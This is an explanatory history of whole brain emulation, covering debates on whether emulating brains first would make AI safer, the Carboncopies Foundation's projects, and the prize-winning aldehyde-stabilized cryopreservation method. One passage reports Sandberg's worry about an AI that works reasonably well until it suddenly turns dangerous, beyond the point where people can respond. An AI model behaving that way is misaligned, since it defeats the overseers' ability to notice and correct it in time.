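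Pessimism about AI also changes the answer. The workshop put the chance of success with conventional AI at 14 percent. If we assume, for illustration, 10 percent for neuromorphic AI and 30 percent for AI that arrives later, in a world with emulations, then the emulation route succeeds 24 percent of the time, and the program helps unless the spillover exceeds about 71 percent. The threshold is this high because the default chance of success is already so low that neuromorphic AI can't reduce it much.

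Bostrom's conclusion was similarly conditional. The case for promoting emulation would appeal most to someone who doubted that people could learn to control AI, and who wasn't too worried about neuromorphic AI, competition among many powers or the second transition. That person would also need to expect emulation and AI at about the same time, since otherwise extra funding would be unlikely to change which came first, and to want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

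### Slow computers and stolen minds

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg examined how the risks would depend on the order in which the technologies arrived. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower. The first emulations would then be slow or few in number, and society would have longer to adjust.

This is hard to reconcile with Salamon's hope of turning four years into four thousand, which requires computers powerful enough to run emulations at a thousand times human speed. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be more dangerous under those conditions. Emulations that arrived early might cause little disruption but have little time for AI safety work, while later ones could think very fast but would be much more disruptive.

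This conclusion can be reconciled with that of the 2011 workshop. Eckersley and Sandberg compared early emulation with late emulation, while the workshop participants considered how a push for emulation would affect the arrival of superintelligence of any kind. Someone could agree with both groups and conclude that early emulation would be better than late emulation, but that trying to get it early is too risky.

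Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, with less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scans would accumulate in the meantime, so the first group of emulations would be larger, which would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

Their other main concern was computer security. Hanson assumed that emulations would pay for the computers they run on. If computing time were easy to steal, a group of emulations could multiply without paying, and the best hackers would gain a great deal of power. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their machines, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they couldn't. They also thought that publishing the technology would make emulation safer if computers were secure, but could make it more dangerous if computers were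 deeply insecure. They leaned towards thinking that computers could be made secure, so they tentatively favoured open research and free software.

Poor security would endanger the emulations too. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) discussed how researchers should treat emulated animals and people. Anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulated person, alter their mind or make a secret copy. A thief with one file could run as many copies of the victim as the thief's hardware allowed, and put them to work or torture them. The risk of theft also weakens the safety case, because a carefully chosen, trustworthy emulation is much less reassuring if somebody else can steal it and edit its values.

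### Opinion in 2014

By 2014 many of the people who had considered the question thought it would be good for emulation to come first, but few expected it to. The clearest evidence of this preference is still the 2009 poll, which covered only people who had chosen to attend a workshop at a conference about advanced AI. The preference also didn't settle what to fund. The 2011 group advised against speeding up emulation, Bostrom supported it only under particular conditions, and Eckersley and Sandberg cautiously favoured open work towards it. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the earlier worry that emulation neuroscience would boost AGI without helping safety, and reports that no consensus developed.

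There was less disagreement about whether AI or emulation would come first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would, even if emulation research went quickly, because partial emulations could lead to neuromorphic AI. Shulman also thought emulation probably wouldn't come first. The median date for human-level AI in the 2011 poll was 2050, earlier than the 2064 median for emulation in Sandberg's 2014 model.

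Mainstream AI researchers barely considered emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from September 2014, reports a survey on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Whole brain emulation was named by 46 percent of participants in AGI conferences, but by none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

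## The Carboncopies Foundation, 2010 to 2026

The neuroscientist Randal Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in May 2010 to bring together the many fields that emulation would draw on. Koene had taken part in the 2007 Oxford workshop. Muehlhauser's interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) credits him with proposing the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. The group said in a launch article, The Kurzweil Library's *Carboncopies* (2010), that it would put practical projects ahead of philosophical debate. That August it held a free two-day conference in San Francisco, directly after the Singularity Summit. Salamon had polled people about emulation at the previous year's summit.

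### A mind as information

The founders avoided the word "uploading" because it sounded like science fiction and people used it loosely. Some meant storing a brain's data, others meant running it, and a few called the same thing "downloading". Carboncopies preferred the term "substrate-independent mind", meaning a mind whose functions can run on hardware other than a biological brain. Carboncopies' *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* describes such a mind as the goal, uploading as the transfer of a particular mind from one medium to another, and whole brain emulation as one way to reach the goal. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, counted six possible routes and called emulation the most conservative because it re-creates the brain's own operations.

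The new term also made the goal more ambitious. Koene wanted minds that could adapt to new environments, and he thought full access to an emulation's workings would make it possible to gradually change its abilities and even what it finds rewarding. Bostrom's later objection about modified emulations implies that this aim is hard to reconcile with the hope that emulations will be safe because they are human.

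Carboncopies argued that such minds are possible because thought and behaviour arise from physical processes in the brain, which a computer can calculate. Its argument also used the Church-Turing thesis, a standard assumption in computer science that a very simple idealised computer can calculate anything another computer can. On this argument, the functions of a mind don't depend on one kind of hardware. The argument relies on the same computability assumption as the Oxford roadmap, and it leaves open whether the copy would be conscious.

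In 2025 Koene proposed an answer to the question of whether an emulation would be conscious, summarised in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). He argued that people know about experience only through reports, including the ones their brains make to themselves. A system will report a first-person point of view if it has a model of the world, includes itself in that model, and relates everything else to its self-model. Koene concluded that a faithful emulation would have subjective experience. The theory gives a decent explanation of why an emulation would say it was conscious, but someone could accept that explanation and still doubt that the emulation would experience anything.

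The founders wanted substrate-independent minds mainly because they saw a mind as valuable information kept in a single fragile place. People protect other information by backing it up and moving it to better hardware, and Carboncopies thought people should do the same with their minds once they could. It considered medical research on ageing commendable but insufficient. Koene told Vice that the idea went back to reading Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* at 13. In the novel, a central computer stores a city's inhabitants in memory banks and can rebuild them. In a 2011 abstract, Koene argued that natural selection shaped brains to preserve genes, but that people care more about preserving the patterns of their own thought.

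A backup protects information, but the original person can still die. The Carboncopies argument depends on the view that a person is a pattern of information and therefore survives as the restored copy. Someone who thinks that a person is a living body would call the copy a successor with the original person's information.

AI was a small part of Carboncopies' early case for emulation. The group suggested that substrate-independent minds could help people keep up with machine intelligence, and that an AGI with a human cognitive architecture would be easier to understand, and perhaps more desirable, than an alien one. It also saw emulation as a possible step towards AGI, and counted this as a benefit.

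### The 2045 Initiative

In February 2011 the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to make people immortal by moving their minds into artificial bodies. It became a much more vocal ally of Carboncopies, with Koene as its science director. Carboncopies presented a technology roadmap at Itskov's congress in Moscow in February 2012. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) reported that Itskov wrote that summer to the 1,266 people on the Forbes billionaires list, offering them immortality and urging them to fund the science.

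A second congress followed in New York in June 2013. Dillow and Krasnove (2013), in *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, list the geneticist George Church and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the speakers, but note that speaking there didn't imply support for Itskov's plan. The Moscow Times (2013) printed the timetable, under which people would control robots remotely with their brains by 2020, surgeons could transplant a living brain into a robot body by 2025, and a mind could move into a computer by 2035.

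The 2025 date passed without a brain transplant. *How Long Is Immortality?*, a sceptical piece from the Center for Genetics and Society, looked for results after the New York congress and found a website claiming 33,816 members, but no sign of a third congress. Itskov had told the BBC in 2016 that he was "100 per cent confident" of making everyone immortal within 30 years, as quoted by The Independent.

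Other advocates at the time also cared mostly about survival. Terasem, a movement that Martine and Bina Rothblatt founded in the United States, had been holding workshops on preserving and reviving human consciousness since the 2000s. Carboncopies shared this aim but paid more attention to neuroscience.

### What Koene thought the roadmap lacked

In the 2014 interview, Koene told Muehlhauser that the people behind the 2008 Oxford report largely agreed it was not really a roadmap. It focused on scanning the brain's structure and had no plan for working out what the scanned parts do.

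Engineers call this second problem system identification. A researcher draws a boundary around a piece of tissue, decides which input and output signals matter, records them, and fits a mathematical function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Theodore Berger, who later became an adviser to Carboncopies, had used the method to build a prosthesis for part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Koene wanted to divide a whole brain into pieces small enough for this method. A wiring map would show how the pieces connect, and recordings from the living brain would help show what each piece does.

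Koene preferred to start with the fruit fly because the worm is a poor model for larger animals. The worm's neurons don't communicate by firing spikes, and each does a specialised job with no backup. In Koene's view, this makes them more like 302 brain regions than 302 human neurons.

Koene guessed that a first draft of an emulated fly was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031. He assumed that recording of brain activity would advance as fast over the next five years as wiring maps had over the previous five. It probably didn't, at least in flies, where recordings still lag far behind the wiring maps. Even so, his dates roughly match the forecasts the Allen Institute reported in 2026.

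### The 2019 workshops

On 16 March 2019 Carboncopies held an online workshop on emulation and AI safety, which board member Keith Wiley summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019). Koene asked whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI by helping people keep pace with it, or make things worse. An emulated person with bad intentions might gain overwhelming power, and brain research might reveal how to build a superintelligent AI that nobody would otherwise have managed to build.

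Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped found and fund AI safety organisations, doubted that emulation was a practical way for people to keep up with AI. He compared people to horses after the invention of the car, when no one could have done much to keep horses competitive. He also worried about emulations that were highly capable but not quite human. If an emulation could gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, emulation might set off its own runaway growth in capability. His general advice was to keep as many options open as possible and to coordinate research better.

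The comparison with horses is a good argument against hoping that people could stay competitive with advanced AI by becoming emulations. It is a weaker argument against Salamon's proposal, in which emulated researchers work on safety before AGI arrives. Those researchers would have to think faster than biological ones but wouldn't have to outcompete a superintelligence.

Sandberg thought the worst kind of AI would work reasonably well until it suddenly became dangerous, when it was too late to respond. He wanted the dangers to show up early, while AI was still manageable. He and Koene also concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily speed up AI much. Wiley's explanation was similar to the roadmap's premise that people can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

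This directly answers Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI, but it fits badly with Koene's own research plan. System identification is a way to find out what each piece of a brain computes, and an AI engineer might use that knowledge. *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, lists possible uses in AI among the expected benefits of reconstructing brain circuits.

The third guest was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who chaired the AGI conference series and is another Carboncopies adviser. Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered systems would do better. Someone who fears rapid self-improvement might see that as an advantage of emulation. Goertzel was more immediately worried about existing AI, which he said people used mainly for "selling, spying, and killing", and he wanted democratic control over it. Wiley objected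 that majorities can mistreat minorities.

In Wiley's account, none of the three guests recommended emulation as a way to make AI safer, even though the host organisation exists to promote emulation.

On 1 June 2019, Carboncopies brought back some of the original Oxford participants for a critical review of the roadmap. The foundation's *Oxford Roadmap Review* describes the event as the start of an update that it planned to write with the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The update group intended to post draft sections for comment and publish some in journals, but the project's page on the foundation's site lists no drafts or published sections. In the meantime, Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in 2025. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* notes that the report was the first review of the field on that scale in almost 20 years.

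### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The foundation's largest research project is a planned competition for people who turn brain data into working models. They currently can't check their models against a known right answer, because no animal's brain, not even the worm's, is fully understood in both its circuits and its functions. Carboncopies therefore wants to test methods on artificial tissue, where it knows the right answer because it built the circuit.

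Carboncopies Foundation (2024) set out the procedure, and its 2025 newsletter adds detail about the software, which it calls BrainGenix:

1. The organisers choose a function for a circuit, such as recalling a whole pattern from a fragment of it.
2. Netmorph, a program that Koene helped develop before founding Carboncopies, grows simulated neurons with branching fibres. This produces a large set of places where synapses could form.
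3. A second program, the Neural Emulation System, chooses and tunes the synapses. It then trains the circuit with known plasticity rules, including the one based on the timing of spikes.
4. The organisers surround the circuit with other simulated tissue, including glia and blood vessels.
5. The software simulates the measurements a laboratory would make. It produces electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging (a technique that makes active neurons light up), with adjustable noise and errors.
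6. Entrants receive these data but not the circuit or its function. They send back a working model and an account of how they made it.
7. The organisers test whether the model performs the hidden function, then compare its activity and structure with the original. Entrants get a report of their errors so that they can improve the method.

The tasks are to become harder in stages, and a few practice circuits will have public answers. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, a reconstruction should keep what is unique to the sample as well as its general function. For example, if the hidden circuit has stored ten particular patterns, an off-the-shelf memory network could do the same kind of task without containing those patterns. It would be a simulation of the circuit rather than an emulation.

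Carboncopies compares the plan to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that helped advance computer vision. Both give competing methods a common test, but ImageNet consists of real photographs, which people could label because they already knew what a dog looked like, and nobody can label a brain circuit that way. The plan is more like training a self-driving car in a simulator, and it has the same weakness, since a method can do well in simulation by relying on features that the real world lacks.

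Generating the tissue and images takes a lot of computing. Thomas Liao, who directs BrainGenix, built a faster version of the software for an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It can search scenes containing billions of pieces of neuron to find the ones that belong in each image. On a graphics processor it produced 942 million pixels of colour image a second, about twice the rate of an ordinary processor. Liao also used simulated clusters of up to 256 machines to test the system that coordinates the work. These results concern speed and do not show whether the tissue is realistic enough.

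In mid-2024 Carboncopies said its competition was a few months from launch and that it hoped to find money for prizes. In December 2025 the launch was still approaching, and in November 2026 the foundation's home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, listed it among the goals for the coming year. There are therefore no competition scores yet, and no evidence that the test can separate good methods from bad ones.

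A method could recover every artificial circuit and still fail on a mouse, because artificial tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers put in and may leave out chemistry that real synapses depend on. The artificial circuits also learn by known rules, while the rules that real brains use are still uncertain. Carboncopies accepts that success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on biological data. Failure may be more informative, because a method that can't recover a small circuit made of simple, known parts is unlikely to do better with a real brain.

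Some models have passed limited tests on real animals. At a Carboncopies workshop in February 2025, Philip Shiu presented a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons, built from the connectome with very simple spiking units. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed the predictions. Janne Lappalainen presented a model of the fly's visual system that learned to detect motion from video clips and matched findings from more than 25 earlier studies. These checks cover a handful of functions, so a model could pass them and be wrong about much of the rest of the brain, whereas an artificial circuit would let the organisers check everything.

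Another speaker, Konrad Kording, argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale, and may require new molecular measurements. If that is right, better benchmarks will help researchers notice their mistakes but won't supply the missing data. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that validation had replaced data availability as the main bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing the same year, still considered data a severe constraint. The two groups may disagree partly because they had different kinds of data in mind, since maps of structure have become plentiful much faster than recordings of activity.

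### Money, people and influence

Carboncopies is small and, according to its *Meet Our Team* page, run entirely by volunteers. It received charitable status in the United States in 2017, according to the donation site Every.org, which lists it under its legal name, *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc*. Koene is president, and the eight-member board also includes Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation. According to the 2025 newsletter, the team has nearly 100 members, many of them outside the United States. Quite a few of the people named on the team page are students.

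The foundation publishes little about its income. Its home page divides spending into operations, education and research without giving amounts, and its *Donate* page itemises only one purchase, $857.14 in June 2024 for processors and memory that upgraded its two servers. The small scale of its volunteer effort and equipment probably helps explain why the Challenge is late.

By its own count, the foundation has held more than 25 workshops and released more than 10 publications. Koene and Deca argued for system identification in *Whole Brain Emulation seeks to Implement a Mind and its General Intelligence*, published in an AGI journal in 2014. In a 2025 paper, Charl Linssen and Koene argued that no single measure can show how faithful an emulation is, so researchers would have to test its memory, skills, behaviour and personal traits as well as its neural activity. They also warned that people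 with less money might get slower or less capable emulations.

These publications don't show that anyone outside the foundation changed course because of it. There is better evidence that Carboncopies can bring people together. It runs Aspirational Neuroscience with the Brain Preservation Foundation, and the project offers $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 the project awarded four papers $25,000 each, paid to their first authors. According to the newsletter, the event overflowed a room for 115 people, and its panel included researchers from Google Research and the Allen Institute. That suggests neuroscientists are interested in decoding memories this way, but the prizes went to finished research, so they don't show that Carboncopies caused any of it.

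Koene still speaks regularly on the subject, including at a Foresight Institute workshop, where he presented *Reining in difficulty time to whole brain emulation* (2023). Samuel Hosovsky, founder of the company uCat, credits Carboncopies with guiding his career in neurotechnology. Angela Thornton, a former board member, wrote a doctoral dissertation at the University of Nottingham in partnership with the foundation. These two testimonials, both from the foundation's home page, are a modest result for 16 years.

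The foundation's two most ambitious projects, its roadmap and the Challenge, have had less effect. Others surveyed the field while the roadmap was unfinished, and ZAPBench already scores models of the zebrafish brain against real recordings. However, a model can predict activity well without having the right internal mechanism, and the Challenge could still test for that if it opens.

Carboncopies has also recently criticized exaggerated claims. When viral posts claimed that somebody had uploaded a fruit fly, it published a rebuttal that warned against "Science by Press Release" and called for agreed standards for validating emulations.

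## The Brain Preservation Technology Prize and the method that won it, 2010 to 2018

The median date for human emulation in Sandberg's 2014 model was 2064, too late for many of the people who hoped to be emulated. Brain preservation would let them wait, because a technician could fix the brain's structure in place at death and store the brain until somebody could scan and emulate it, even if that took centuries.

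Someone whose brain is in frozen storage doesn't need emulation by any particular date, as long as society survives and the freezer keeps running. The hope of surviving death is therefore a weaker reason than AI safety to hurry emulation research.

Kenneth Hayworth, one of the neuroscientists at the 2007 Oxford workshop, co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in May 2009. He hoped for more than preserving brains, and told Scientific American in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that people are "destined to eventually replace our biological bodies and minds" with better synthetic ones.

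### The prize

In 2010 the entrepreneur Saar Wilf put up $100,000 for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize. Researchers could already preserve small pieces of brain by freezing or with chemicals, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Proposal for a Brain Preservation Technology Prize* estimated that, with enough money and attention, they could preserve a whole brain in about five years. The foundation also meant the prize as a challenge to cryonics organisations, which store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Fight Aging!'s *The Brain Preservation Technology Prize* reproduced the foundation's message to Alcor, the largest of these organisations, and other providers: "Demonstrate the quality of your product in a rigorous, independent, and open way". Hayworth said in an interview published by diyhpl.us, *Verifiable brain preservation*,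 that none of them entered.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) asked for a surgical technique that could inexpensively preserve an entire human brain for more than 100 years. Every nerve fibre and synapse had to remain intact and traceable under an electron microscope. At the time, nobody had shown preservation of that quality in a piece of brain larger than a cubic millimetre.

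The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview* describes two stages of the contest. In the first, entrants had to preserve a whole mouse brain, or one of similar size, using any laboratory technique. In the second, they had to preserve a large brain, such as a pig's, using a procedure that surgeons could adapt for hospital patients, potentially for less than $20,000. The first stage was worth a quarter of the purse and the second the rest. Winners also had to publish their method in a reputable scientific journal.

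By 2016 the purse had grown to $106,940. That February, the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded $26,735 to a team from 21st Century Medicine, a Californian cryobiology company, for preserving a rabbit brain, according to the foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*. The same team won the large-mammal prize on 13 March 2018 for preserving a pig brain (Wiley, 2018, *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*). The second award was $80,000, according to the foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*.

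### Why earlier methods failed

Water expands and forms crystals as it freezes. In a brain with no antifreeze, the crystals tear cell membranes and push tissue aside. Cryonics organisations had dealt with much of this problem through vitrification, a technique pioneered by Greg Fahy of 21st Century Medicine. At a high enough concentration of antifreeze, water hardens into a glass without forming crystals.

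Fahy's company first tried for the prize with its best vitrification method. The method prevented ice but shrank the brain to half its original size. Antifreeze reaches the brain through blood vessels, whose lining forms the blood-brain barrier. Water crosses this barrier more easily than antifreeze does, so concentrated antifreeze in the vessels draws water out of the brain faster than antifreeze can enter to replace it.

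In the 2026 study *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, researchers gradually loaded unfixed mouse brains with antifreeze, and the brains shrank to about 45 percent of their normal mass. Hayworth accepted that shrinkage doesn't necessarily destroy a brain's wiring. But it presses the nerve fibres together so tightly that microscopists can't follow them, so nobody could show that the wiring had survived.

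The rival entry, from Shawn Mikula of the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology in Germany, avoided low temperatures altogether by fixing mouse brains with chemicals and embedding them in plastic. But embedding requires osmium, which is expensive and penetrates slowly, and harsh solvents, which remove some of the brain's molecules. Mikula came very close to winning, but Hayworth disqualified his entry after finding damage deep inside the brain.

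### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, step by step

The winning idea came from Aurelia Song, a recent MIT graduate who then published as Robert McIntyre. Song had volunteered for the foundation. Song and Dever recount in *Brain Freeze* that Song persuaded 21st Century Medicine to try fixing the brain first and vitrifying it afterwards. K. Eric Drexler had discussed this combination in *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but apparently nobody had seriously tested it on a whole mammalian brain. The foundation helped pay for the experiments. According to *Update on the Brain Preservation Foundation Prize*, so did users of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI.

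McIntyre and Fahy published the method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015. It has six steps:

1. **Washout.** With the animal alive under deep anaesthesia, the team connects a pump to its arteries and flushes out the blood with a clear solution. Leftover blood cells and clots could block small vessels, and the later chemicals would never reach the tissue those vessels supply.
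2. **Fixation.** The pump then delivers a 3 percent solution of glutaraldehyde, which ties proteins to each other and to the cell's internal skeleton. Decay almost stops within a few minutes. After about an hour, the brain is stable enough to sit at room temperature for days.
3. **Opening the blood-brain barrier.** Sodium dodecyl sulphate, a detergent, makes the barrier easier to cross. Without it, the antifreeze would enter the tissue too slowly and the brain could shrink.
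4. **Loading the antifreeze.** Over several hours, the team raises the concentration of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, to 65 percent. A sudden jump would pull water out of the cells. Because fixation has already stopped the decay, the team can take its time and work near room temperature, where antifreeze spreads more easily.
5. **Cooling.** The brain goes into a freezer at −135 °C and hardens into glass without forming ice.
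6. **Rewarming.** To examine the brain, the team warms it and removes the antifreeze, either by pumping it out through the vessels or by letting it seep out of thin slices. The tissue is then in the same state as an ordinary fixed brain, and technicians can stain it for electron microscopy.

The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) quotes the paper on the slow loading, storage temperature and two ways of removing the antifreeze. The 3 and 65 percent concentrations come from *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024). The timing of fixation comes from the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*.

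Fixation prevents the shrinkage, but researchers haven't established exactly why. McKenzie and colleagues suggest it may strengthen cell membranes against water loss, keep blood vessels open, or make cells more permeable to antifreeze.

Fixation and cooling each make up for a weakness in the other. A fixed brain still changes slowly at room temperature, and cooling slows those changes enormously. Song and Dever's rule of thumb is that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, a century at −135 °C allows about as much chemical change as six hours at body temperature. Six hours without a blood supply would ruin an unfixed brain, but a fixed one can easily tolerate it. Fixation also means a freezer could fail for a few days without seriously harming the brain.

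### How the judges checked the brains

The Brain Preservation Foundation lists two judges, Hayworth and the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. On 25 September 2015, Hayworth and the writer Michael Shermer, one of the foundation's advisers, watched the whole procedure on the rabbit used for the winning entry. The brain spent that night at −135 °C, and Hayworth saw it come out the next day as a solid glass. He then took ordinary electron microscope images of hundreds of regions and used an ion-beam microscope to make three-dimensional images at three widely spaced sites. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* includes examples from the cortex and several deeper regions. After four months the judges were satisfied. The tissue looked the same as tissue from brains that the team had fixed but never cooled.

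Hayworth watched the pig brain being rewarmed and dissected and found no sign of ice damage. Technicians cut slices 0.1 to 0.2 mm thick from four blocks, and Hayworth imaged one site in each of four slices, chosen more or less at random. He also imaged several other regions, with similar results. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the synapses seemed as well preserved as in other brains that neuroscientists fix for mapping, and the nerve fibres looked traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat molecules inside some cells, which didn't appear to make tracing much harder.

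This is good evidence that ASC can preserve wiring across a whole brain, but it comes from very small samples. The three-dimensional images of the pig brain that the foundation published cover less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre in total. Hayworth wrote in a fundraising letter for the evaluation that the original rules required judges to cut each brain at 1 mm intervals and survey every cut face, but the published account of the pig evaluation describes spot checks instead. Spot checks would probably catch a problem that affected most of the brain, such as ice or general shrinkage, but could miss a small region that the chemicals never reached.

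The judging wasn't fully independent either. Hayworth ran the organisation that had set the challenge and helped fund the winner's experiments, and the winner had once volunteered there. However, Hayworth disqualified the competing entry over a hidden flaw, and the foundation put the image data online so that other microscopists could check his conclusions.

Nobody has directly tested the 100-year storage requirement. The rabbit brain was stored for one night. The case for century-long storage rests on the well-understood physics of glass at −135 °C, so this gap is smaller than the others.

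### Does the structure hold the memories?

Preserving synapses preserves a person only if synapses, or other structures that survive with them, store that person's memories. There are good reasons to think they do. Patients whom surgeons cool until the brain's electrical activity stops keep their long-term memories when they recover, as did the near-drowning survivors cited in the roadmap. McKenzie and colleagues also cite experiments in which worms kept signs of a long-term memory after being frozen and thawed. Memories of the last few moments may well depend on electrical activity and would probably be lost.

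Showing which structures matter is harder. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive proof was still lacking.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details.

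The respondents were less confident that anyone could read those memories from a preserved brain. They estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved with ASC would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". They also answered two questions about whether somebody could in theory build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour.

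| What researchers would have | What they would try to do | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| A brain successfully preserved with ASC | Decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| A detailed structural map of the brain, plus activity recordings from other animals of the species | Build an emulation with the original animal's memories | 40% |
| A complete structural map, plus detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells | Build an emulation with the original animal's memories | 62% |

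Few respondents gave answers close to the median of 41 percent. Their answers clustered near 10 percent and 75 percent, so the field looks divided rather than mildly doubtful. The median was 30 percent among the memory specialists and 50 percent in the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The jump from 40 to 62 percent suggests that many neuroscientists think a map needs to be supplemented with recordings. In answer to another question, 46.5 percent said that reading a memory might also require measurements of the brain's changing activity. If so, preserving a brain for later emulation would require recording the patient's brain cells in detail before death, which is far beyond current methods.

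Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded to the survey, and about a quarter of those who started didn't finish. Two of the three authors work for organisations involved in brain preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 or $20, which should have reduced the number of people who responded because of their existing views on uploading. The figures assume that the preservation went perfectly, so a real patient's chances would be lower.

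The same respondents gave median dates of 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The human date is about 60 years later than Sandberg's median and much later than the "few decades" that scientists gave the Allen Institute. If the survey's estimate is more accurate, someone preserved today would need to be stored for roughly the full century that the prize required.

### Is synaptic structure enough?

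Even if memory is structural, it may depend on chemical details that the judges' images don't show, such as which receptors and ion channels each synapse contains and their states. The foundation acknowledges that nobody knows which of these details memory requires. It has said it will offer further prizes, judged by other methods, if neuroscientists discover that something important was missing.

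Some evidence suggests that ASC preserves many proteins. In other tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde, researchers have used antibodies to locate many of the proteins that neurons need. Hayworth thinks ASC probably preserves the identities and positions of ion channels, and McKenzie and colleagues expect most proteins to stay in place, although fixation can change their shapes. ASC also disturbs the distribution of small molecules and ions, but this may not matter, because people can recover with their memories intact from brief losses of blood supply that disturb it too.

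McKenzie and colleagues also argue that, in theory, a future scanner might not need every molecule. The levels of many molecules rise and fall together, so missing ones could reasonably be guessed from the rest. Testing this would require decoding a memory from preserved tissue, which is the goal of the Aspirational Neuroscience prize.

### Would it work for dying patients?

The animals in the prize-winning work were in nearly ideal condition. Their hearts were still beating when the procedure began, so the pump could take over without leaving the brain short of oxygen. For people, the law generally requires a team to wait until after death. The brain may have been failing for hours or days by then, and its blood vessels soon become hard to refill.

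Song later found, through hundreds of experiments on rats and mice, that the pump had to start within 12 minutes of death in animals already given a blood thinner. After a longer delay, parts of the vessel network stayed blocked, leaving patches of ruined tissue beside perfectly preserved ones. Future Timeline (2026) reports that a later study of pigs found a similar limit of about 14 minutes.

This kind of damage can be invisible under a light microscope. Song examined the outer tissue of a human brain that had gone into fixative some time after death. The tissue looked intact under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed ruined synapses and many holes.

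Soaking a brain in fixative and antifreeze avoids the problem of blocked vessels, but it is very slow. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) soaked three whole human brains and used CT scans to show that the antifreeze took about nine months to spread throughout the tissue. They checked the fine structure only in small samples of dog brain. In a first trial, ice damaged the white matter because the antifreeze hadn't had time to spread evenly, but a slower procedure gave good results. This suggests that cooling needn't damage a brain that is already fixed. However, fixative also takes weeks or months to soak into a human brain, and the inner regions can decay in that time.

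As of 2024, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no published procedure that had reliably preserved the whole wiring of a human brain. When the foundation awarded the pig prize, it said that one laboratory success couldn't establish the quality control that patients should expect, and that it didn't support offering ASC or any other method to people. Song had already left 21st Century Medicine to start Nectome, a company that aimed to offer brain preservation to people.

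### The objection from cryonics

Most cryonics advocates rejected fixation because they wanted to revive the original body. They knew of no way to undo the chemical bonds that glutaraldehyde forms, and Alcor's instructions for a member's death rule out embalming. When the foundation announced the pig prize, it agreed that fixation makes biological revival impossible and said that it produces "a very, very dead brain." McKenzie and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that reversing the bonds is far beyond current technology.

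The objection is strongest for people who think an emulation would be only a copy. Fixation would end whatever chance they had of waking in their own body, and they don't regard emulation as survival. People who expect to survive as an emulation have little reason to object. Hayworth called ASC "cryonics for uploaders."

Hayworth replies that ordinary cryonics offers no realistic route to biological revival either. Nobody has revived a mammal after storage at these temperatures, and the shrinkage made it impossible to verify that the brain's wiring survived. He prefers a method whose results a microscopist can check today. That is a reasonable standard for judging a preservation method, but it doesn't show how likely uploading is compared with biological repair.

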